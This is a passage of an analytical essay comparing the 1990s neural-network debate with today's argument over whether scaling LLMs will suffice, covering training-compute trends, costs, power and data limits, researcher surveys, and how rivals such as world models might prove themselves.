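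Proponents can add that AlexNet's rivals could have bought the same graphics cards. Several groups had been using graphics processors for neural networks since the mid-2000s, so Krizhevsky's choice was hardly luck. The hardware lottery explains why neural networks won in 2012 rather than 1995, but much less of why they won at all.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg reply that success and specialisation reinforce each other. Other kinds of hardware go unused because nothing supports them, and the lack of users keeps that support from developing. They worry about an "innovation monoculture", in which a single flaw in the favoured approach could hold back the whole field. Their remedy is to make the dominant chips more general. Nvidia did this with its graphics processors before AlexNet, which made chips designed for games useful for other work.

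The dispute is hard to settle because it depends on how losing ideas would have performed on machines that nobody built, as Hooker admits. But her account supports one of the proponents' claims, that a fault in the machines can look exactly like a fault in the method. A critic who watched a deep network run slowly on a 1995 workstation had no way to tell that other hardware would suit it better.

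Proponents also have a reason to be more hopeful now. In the 1990s, neural network researchers had to wait for other industries to produce what they needed. Today several of the world's richest companies are trying to supply whatever deep learning lacks, so a shortage that money can fix is much more likely to end soon.

### Repeating the jump of 1998 to 2012

In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known. The run used 200,000 chips and about $5\times10^{26}$ operations, a billion times as many operations as AlexNet. The leading companies rarely publish such figures now, and outside estimates are rough. For example, two of Epoch's figures for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of three.

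According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If so, training a leading model of mid-2026 took around $2.5\times10^{27}$ operations, though the figure could easily be half or a third of that.

If computation grows by a factor $g$ each year, a jump as large as the one from 1998 to 2012 takes

$$t=\frac{\ln 168{,}000}{\ln g}$$

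years. At the present rate, $g=5$ and $t$ is about 7.5 years, roughly half as long as the first time. On this measure, the resources that rescued neural networks are arriving faster than ever.

The growth rate of training compute depends on trends that may not last. Epoch AI found that training runs have grown 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a company that waits can use better chips and methods. Runs were on course to reach that length around 2027. Unless companies compensate by using more chips, growth in training compute would then slow from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold. In the long run, training compute also cannot grow faster than the supply of chips, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

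| What sets the pace | Growth per year | Years for a 168,000-fold jump |
|---|---|---|
| The jump from 1998 to 2012 | 2.4× | 14 |
| Trend in training computation since 2020 | 5× | 7.5 |
| The same trend once runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 9.4 |
| Supply of AI chips | 2.5× | 13 |
| Cheaper chips alone, with level spending | 1.49× | 30 |

The bottom row is the fairest comparison with the increase in computing power from 1998 to 2012, which cost researchers almost nothing extra. A dollar now buys 49% more AI computing power each year, so a company with a flat budget would wait about thirty years for the same increase.

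To make the jump in 7.5 years, companies would have to keep increasing their spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year, which multiplies it by about 12,000 over 7.5 years. Few companies reveal what a single run costs, so this is hard to convert into dollars. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and Epoch puts its training at about $3.4\times10^{25}$ operations. Grok 4 used about fifteen times as many. At the same price per operation, its training would have cost around half a billion dollars, and 12,000 times that is $6 trillion. The estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, but even $2 trillion would be unaffordable.

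Deep learning may not need such a jump. The news site Transformer points out that GPT-5 used less pre-training computation than the model before it, although the earlier pattern would have called for about a hundred times as much as GPT-4. Test scores still rose, partly because OpenAI focused on reinforcement learning. But nobody knows how much the gains of the next few years will depend on much larger training runs. In vision, the step from handwritten digits to photographs took 168,000 times the computation, but that figure can't be used to calculate how much the advances people want now would need.

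### How much capacity is left to borrow

In 2012 AlexNet used two graphics cards, when gamers owned many millions of them. Using 100,000 times as many would only have required buying more of a product already in the shops. Grok 4's chips had roughly 1% of the computing power of all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025, so even with all of those chips, a training run of the same length could have been at most about a hundred times larger.

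The leading developers still have some room to expand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller developers use most of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the total. If they had 20% and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

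Training also competes with serving customers for the same chips. A June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a rough estimate that the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the world's chips can process for users is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. AlexNet faced no such competition in 2012 because it had no paying users.

Money is not yet the tightest limit. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion that investors have since lent for the programme. Broadcom, which benefits from the sale of the chips, promised to cover part of the loss on most of them if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent $24 billion with this protection at 5.75% interest, and $4.5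 billion without it at 8.5%. So lenders will take a risk on future revenue from AI if they are paid more interest.

Such borrowing can't grow fast for long. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have used up the slack, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if this spending more than doubled every year. That would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash from their operations.

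AlexNet was trained on a computer that plugged into a wall socket, whereas AI chips worldwide now draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to the state of New York. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, takes around two years to build. Epoch expects present trends to continue until 2030 without a lack of power stopping them. But the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, when it reached 1.9 gigawatts. If it tripled every year for another 7.5 years, it would reach about 7,000 gigawatts, roughly twice the average output of all the world's power stations today. OpenAI expects slower growth through 2027, and more efficient chips will help, but at some point in a second jump electricity would become a serious limit.

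Text may be the hardest resource to increase. The computation needed for pre-training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of words. If both grow by the same factor, 168,000 times the computation requires about 410 times as much text. In 2009 researchers had used very few of the photographs on the web, whereas LLM developers have already used much of the good text there and can't order more from a supplier. They can train on the same text several times, have models write new text, or turn to video. Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem, because the model's own attempts serve as training data. Each of these substitutes works to some extent, but no one has shown that they could replace 400 times the text on the web.

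Epoch sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029, even if growth in computation slows by then, since existing chips would keep working, new ones would improve, and researchers could still find better methods. More likely, one of the main causes of progress will weaken over several years. Proponents can still say that deep learning is limited only by resources, but that is reassuring only if somebody can supply them, which was far easier in 2012 than it will be in 2032.

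### Sorting today's objections

The resource explanation applies to a present objection only if more resources would resolve it. This is simple to check, because a limit of resources should ease as data, computation and engineering skill increase, while a limit of principle should remain until somebody changes the design. Skeptics most often object that LLMs are unreliable, stop learning once released, need far too much data, and don't understand the physical world.

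Unreliability looks like a limit of resources wherever a computer can check the work. Suppose a model gets a difficult step right only half the time, but a checker catches every mistake. If the model makes ten independent tries at each step, all ten will fail on only about one step in a thousand, so more computation can make the results more reliable. The best recent evidence is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. Claude makes mistakes, but Lean checked every step of the proof, and Lean's community certified it as correct.

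The question is undecided for tasks whose steps nobody can check. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps will usually fail a task of 100 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, it will succeed about 90% of the time, and at 0.01%, about 99%. A steady fall in errors would therefore answer the objection, even if models never became perfect. In November 2026 Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though those two lead its index of capabilities. The problem therefore remains, but a single test can't show how fast it is shrinking. Epoch could settle much of the question by repeating the same tasks every year.

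The objection about learning after release is partly about money. A company can in principle change a model's weights at any time. But a network trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned earlier. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Hooker lists it among the ways that networks differ from brains. The crude remedy is to retrain from the start on old and new material together, which is severely limited by resources. For a model that costs half a billion dollars to train, doing this every night would cost about $180 billion a year, even if each run took one night instead of months.

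People want a model that learns from an afternoon's work as efficiently as an employee does. It is not yet known whether backpropagation can do this. Models can already do part of the job without changing any weights, by writing notes for themselves and reading them later, and a proponent of deep learning can argue that better notes will be enough. No leading company has yet shown a widely used model that learns its job by updating its own weights as it works. For several years these companies have had a strong commercial reason to build one, which is slight evidence against the view that it needs only a little more engineering.

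Data efficiency is the closest case to a limit of principle, because there is theory to support it. Geman and colleagues showed that a flexible learner with few built-in assumptions needs many examples, and that remains true. But a pre-trained LLM no longer fits that description when it meets a new task. It has already acquired assumptions from a vast amount of text and can then learn some tasks from a handful of examples. The theory implies that the assumptions have to come from somewhere, but it does not establish how few resources a machine could use to acquire them.

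People can learn to drive in ten or twenty hours. This rules out a limit of principle on how efficiently learning machines in general can learn, but not on networks trained by backpropagation. Whether those networks have such a limit is also undecided, and the question matters more than it used to. While text was plentiful, an inefficient network could be trained on more of it. Once text runs short, inefficiency limits what the network can learn, and further progress depends on better data efficiency.

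LeCun's objection about the physical world includes a real limit of principle. No system, human or artificial, can predict every detail of what it will see next. But this limit comes from the world, not from deep networks, and it counts only against training a model to make such predictions. It does not show that deep networks can't learn physics, and LeCun doesn't claim that it does.

He is also right that a model cannot give a probability to every possible picture, but it can draw a good one without doing so. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in December 2026 that American adults could pick out images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025 they managed 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So networks have learned a great deal about how the world looks. Predicting what will happen when a robot pulls the bottom plate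 from a stack is a different skill, though, and realistic pictures are weak evidence that a network has it.

The objection is therefore also undecided for robots. Part of the difficulty is surely a shortage of data, since the web is full of photographs and text but has few records of what a hand felt and did while loading a dishwasher. Gamers paid for graphics processors and holidaymakers filled the web with pictures for their own reasons, but no other industry has had a reason to collect records like these. If the shortage is the whole problem, companies can solve it by paying for recordings of people and robots doing such tasks. If LeCun is right, they will also need a different training method.

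Skeptics have not shown that any of the four objections reflects a limit of principle for deep learning. But the only broad case in which proponents have shown that more resources would answer an objection is work a computer can check.

### Then and now

| | 1998 to 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training computation | 2.4× a year | About 5× a year since 2020 |
| Cost of a 168,000-fold jump | Two $500 graphics cards | About 12,000 times the present cost of a run |
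| Who paid to develop the chips | Gamers | AI companies and their lenders |
| Unused chips | Millions of graphics cards in the shops | At most about 100 times Grok 4's share |
| Unused data | Most photographs on the web | Little good text, but plenty of video |
| Electricity | A wall socket | Tens of gigawatts |
| Main objections | Deep networks are too hard to train and need too many examples | Unreliability, no learning after release, hunger for data, poor grasp of the physical world |
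| Kind of limit | Mostly of resources, as it turned out | Of resources where a computer can check the work, otherwise mostly undecided |

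## Who dismisses whom today, and how a rival could show its worth

Nobody yet knows which faults of LLMs more resources will remove, so researchers have to choose which approaches to pursue on incomplete evidence, as they did in the 1990s. People who compare today's debate to the neural network revival disagree about who corresponds to whom. Most AI researchers now work with deep learning, which puts LeCun, Marcus and Sutton in the minority position Hinton held in 2000. Yet in polls most researchers doubt that scaling will lead to AGI, so proponents of scaling can also claim to disagree with the majority of their field.

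### The AAAI poll

The best-known figure comes from AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. The society asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" was likely to yield AGI, and 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly at universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

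Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, treats the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered questions on reasoning, and 31% answered questions on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% is based on roughly 150 to 260 people, some of whom may have picked the topic because they had strong views on it.

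The wording is also loose, since "current AI approaches" could mean LLMs, deep learning or everything the field now does. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* described the society's question as whether neural networks alone would be enough. Fortune (2025) set the result beside LeCun's remark that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". Someone who expects AGI to come from a new kind of deep network could answer "unlikely" and agree with LeCun, yet still think that neural networks alone will be enough.

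Another question in the survey seems to favour Marcus. When AAAI asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would need, 61.8% of respondents said at least half. But it is hard to know how they worked out a percentage. Lean checked every step of the Riemann proof, for example, and nobody could say whether that made the work 10% or 90% symbolic.

### Later surveys, and opinion inside the companies

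In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), about 71% of respondents were skeptical that current LLM systems are intelligent, and about 60% were skeptical that future systems using similar technology would be. Respondents who were trying to build intelligent systems were more likely to call LLMs intelligent. Their work may have shaped that opinion, or people who already held it may have been more likely to choose such work.

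Other surveys mostly concern dates and consequences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, summarises the answers of people who had published at leading venues as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records when AGI would arrive. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports a median date of 2050. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI had to outdo the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. Lee contrasts this with an October 2026 report by the investor Nathan Benaich, who predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it.

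None of these figures shows whether opinion about scaling has changed since the AAAI survey. Its respondents answered before AI models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, and long before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Asking the same people the same question again would be cheap, and we would learn more from it than from another poll about dates.

People at the leading companies sound very different. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks for tools to slow AI development if necessary and says that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories may know about models that outsiders have not seen, but many also have a financial interest in their employers, and the petition doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagree.

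The two groups contradict each other less than they seem to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes whether scaling will keep bringing gains from whether those gains will be enough for general intelligence. A researcher can answer yes to the first question and no to the second, as Sutskever did in November 2025. He also added a supporting comment to the July statement.

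So proponents are a minority among academics on the second question, but they are hardly dismissed. They run the companies that receive most of the money, and the academics who doubt them use their products.

### How far the old mistake discredits the new poll

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) provides some direct evidence of how well such polls worked around the time of AlexNet. Between November 2012 and May 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts which approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many of 17 options as they liked.

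| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

AlexNet's three ingredients, neural networks, hardware and data, ranked fourth, fifth and sixth in the survey. These experts had not written off neural networks, but they did not foresee that the three together were about to transform the field. The sample was mixed, only 170 of 549 people replied, and most of those had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted.

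The last row shows that almost nobody expected Bayesian networks to contribute much to human-level AI, even though they had helped to push neural networks aside. Researchers can work with a method for years because it solves their immediate problem, without believing that it leads to AGI. AAAI's respondents may feel the same way about deep learning. Users of Bayesian networks and support vector machines seldom had to defend as large a claim as scaling proponents now make, so researchers today can doubt that claim without dismissing deep learning.

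More recently, AI100 (2021), a report from Stanford's long-running study of AI, suggested that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end". It predicted that researchers would combine general learning methods with more hand-built, special-purpose ones. Instead, deep learning became even more dominant after ChatGPT appeared the following year.

The critics of the 1990s erred mainly in judging how far more data and computation would take a method. AAAI asked its respondents to judge the same thing, which is a good reason to discount the 76%. But the respondents could try the method themselves every day, whereas many critics of neural networks had never trained one that worked. Unlike vision researchers in 2011, most respondents had to infer the effects of scale from whatever the companies released, because a university group cannot afford to train a leading model. The poll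 is weak evidence that scaling alone will not reach AGI, and since AAAI did not ask whether progress is about to stop, it provides no evidence about that.

### A minority with a billion dollars

Before 2012, neural network researchers had their papers rejected and had to hold their own workshop when a conference turned them away. Researchers pursuing alternatives to LLMs have a much easier time today. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), LeCun's company AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion. Without adjusting for inflation, that is 23 times what Google paid for Hinton's firm after AlexNet had won. In April 2026, LeCun told a standing-room-only crowd at Brown University that "AI sucks", in a lecture that the provost's office helped to organise.

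Like AMI, Odyssey is a well-funded rival. It builds models that simulate the physical world, and in June 2026 it raised €267 million from investors including Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD (The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026). Amazon has also invested heavily in Anthropic, and Nvidia sells chips to most LLM developers, so both companies are betting on more than one outcome. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and a smaller company, Overworld. Overworld's founder, Louis Castricato, was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he left Brown to start it. He thought fundamental research on LLMs was over and that "now it's just applications".

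Skeptics nevertheless complain that LLMs starve other research. According to Voss, François Chollet, who created a well-known test of abstract reasoning, said in 2024 that the industry's focus on LLMs had set AGI back by five to ten years. The philosopher David Danks told Communications of the ACM in 2023 that the field should "let a thousand AIs bloom". *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), which predates ChatGPT, cites earlier work suggesting that commercial influence could concentrate research on the designs with the best short-term prospects. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter of AAAI's report that Brooks chaired, 74% of respondents agreed that hype was driving the direction of research. Only 36% of those surveyed answered these questions, and the chapter includes a warning that they were self-selected.

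Both descriptions are accurate, because they compare the rivals' money with different things. The world spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, so everything AMI has raised would cover about nine hours of that spending. It would pay for perhaps two training runs the size of Grok 4's. But showing that a new idea works can take far less, as AlexNet did with two graphics cards. A billion dollars is ample for a convincing demonstration, though far too little to compete with LLMs on every task.

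The money also goes to a few famous people. LeCun has a Turing Award, and Li built ImageNet. Their success with investors is weak evidence about the prospects of an unknown graduate student with a strange idea. Such a student more closely resembles the neural network researchers of 2000, and may well be worse off than they were. Chollet's complaint is probably strongest when applied to these students, although nobody can measure research that was never done, and his figure of five to ten years is a guess.

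Generous funding makes failure more informative. In 1995, supporters of neural networks could rightly blame disappointing results on slow computers and small datasets. If AMI has little to show after several years, its supporters will find it much harder to blame a lack of resources.

### What the rivals can show so far

Before 2012, close observers could see neural networks doing well on handwritten digits, speech and traffic signs. These successes were narrow, but most came on public tests where the favoured methods also competed.

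World models have produced less. In June 2025 LeCun's group at Meta released V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. Given only pictures of the goal, it could control an arm in a laboratory it had never seen, and it picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts. Sixty-two hours is very little practice, which fits LeCun's claim that a system can learn most of what it needs by watching. But the step from moving a cup across a table to loading a dishwasher is about as large as the earlier step from reading a digit to recognising the contents of a photograph.

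The news since then has been mixed. Tech Times describes May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle that support the theory behind his design but show that current models remain brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report from September, quotes an AMI vice president as saying the company was still in a "research and building phase". World Labs has a working system, Marble, which can generate game environments for players to explore. These demonstrations are hard to score, and they can look good without outperforming a rival.

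Symbolic methods have a much better commercial record than neural networks had in 2011. AAAI notes that engineers use automated reasoning programs to verify computer hardware, software and communications protocols. These programs can guarantee their answers, which LLMs cannot do. But symbolic methods have shown little sign of spreading from these established uses to language or vision unless combined with neural networks.

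Hybrids of neural and symbolic methods have come closest to an AlexNet moment. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic program that deduced facts about diagrams. General-purpose LLMs could not match them at the time, but a year later LLMs that reasoned in ordinary language solved five of that year's six problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis then used Lean alongside an LLM. Unlike the established method that AlexNet beat in 2012, LLMs caught up with their rival in mathematics and then used its tools.

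A fourth result comes from Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, which consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, working alone at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, published a network with 7 million parameters that solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version of the test. The network repeatedly revises its own answer, and it beat several LLMs that were thousands of times larger. OpenAI's o3 had already reached 76% in December 2024, but with far more computation. The small network can solve only the kind of puzzle it was trained on, and it learns by backpropagation, so it is at most a rival to LLMs, not to deep learning.

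On this evidence, the rivals are roughly where neural networks were in 2003, with good results on small problems but no proof that these will carry over to large ones. Neural networks advanced from that stage to AlexNet in nine years, but capsule networks also reached it and got no further.

### Looking for another ImageNet

The ImageNet contest settled an argument because it was public and easy to enter, skeptics had said beforehand that they would believe results on real photographs, and the winning margin was far too large to be luck.

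General tests for LLMs have few of these features. Humanity's Last Exam favours systems that have read enormous amounts of text, so a rival would have to compete where LLMs are strongest. The leading model already scores 74%, and another ten points would look like a routine improvement. Companies can also choose training tasks that resemble such tests, as Sutskever suspects they do, so it is hard to tell whether a higher score comes from a better method or from better preparation.

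ARC-AGI is much closer to ImageNet in spirit. Its practice puzzles are public, and the annual prize contest limits how much computing power an entry can use, so a large budget helps less. Jolicoeur-Martineau's result shows that one person can still beat famous models there. But object recognition was already part of vision researchers' work, while hardly anyone needs a program that solves coloured-grid puzzles. A small program that solved every puzzle would impress people but persuade few of them to abandon LLMs.

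Solving an open problem in mathematics would be more persuasive. Anyone can download the proof-checking software Lean, which treats a student's proof the same way as a company's. A system that proved a famous conjecture without a language model would change minds within days. But a small team would be far more likely to start with an LLM, because LLMs are already so good at mathematics, and its success would then be evidence for both sides.

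A rival's best chance is a task that LLMs have not yet mastered, such as housework. Li's laboratory at Stanford has built BEHAVIOR, a simulation of everyday activities in realistic homes. Its first contest, in 2025, had 50 household tasks and 10,000 recorded demonstrations for entrants to learn from. A small independent team led by Ilia Larchenko won with a score of only 26%, which left plenty of room for an improvement as large as AlexNet's. The team adapted a robot control model from the company Physical Intelligence, which had built on a network pre-trained on pictures and text. A small team can therefore still win a contest like this, but the easiest way is to build on the majority's work.

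Success in a simulator would not be enough either. Roboticists have long joked that simulated agents are "doomed to succeed", and AAAI raises this as a serious question. In its survey, 72% of those who answered the questions on embodied AI considered real robots useful or essential for this research. A convincing test would use the same robot in real kitchens that no team had seen, and give every team the same recordings to train on. One team could control the robot with an LLM and another with a world model.

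Such a test would be expensive, partly for a statistical reason. Suppose each of two systems tries to load a dishwasher in $n$ homes, and each succeeds about half the time. The difference between their success rates then has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}+\frac{0.25}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

With 100 homes per system, the standard error is 7 percentage points, so a lead of 10.9 points, as large as AlexNet's, could easily be luck. To make that lead three times the standard error, each system would need about 380 homes, or somewhat fewer if both were tried in the same homes. The ImageNet organisers could test an entry on another thousand photographs for almost nothing, but each extra home requires a visit and a robot. AMI or World Labs could pay for a trial on that scale, but two students and their supervisor would need somebody else to build the test, as Li did with ImageNet.
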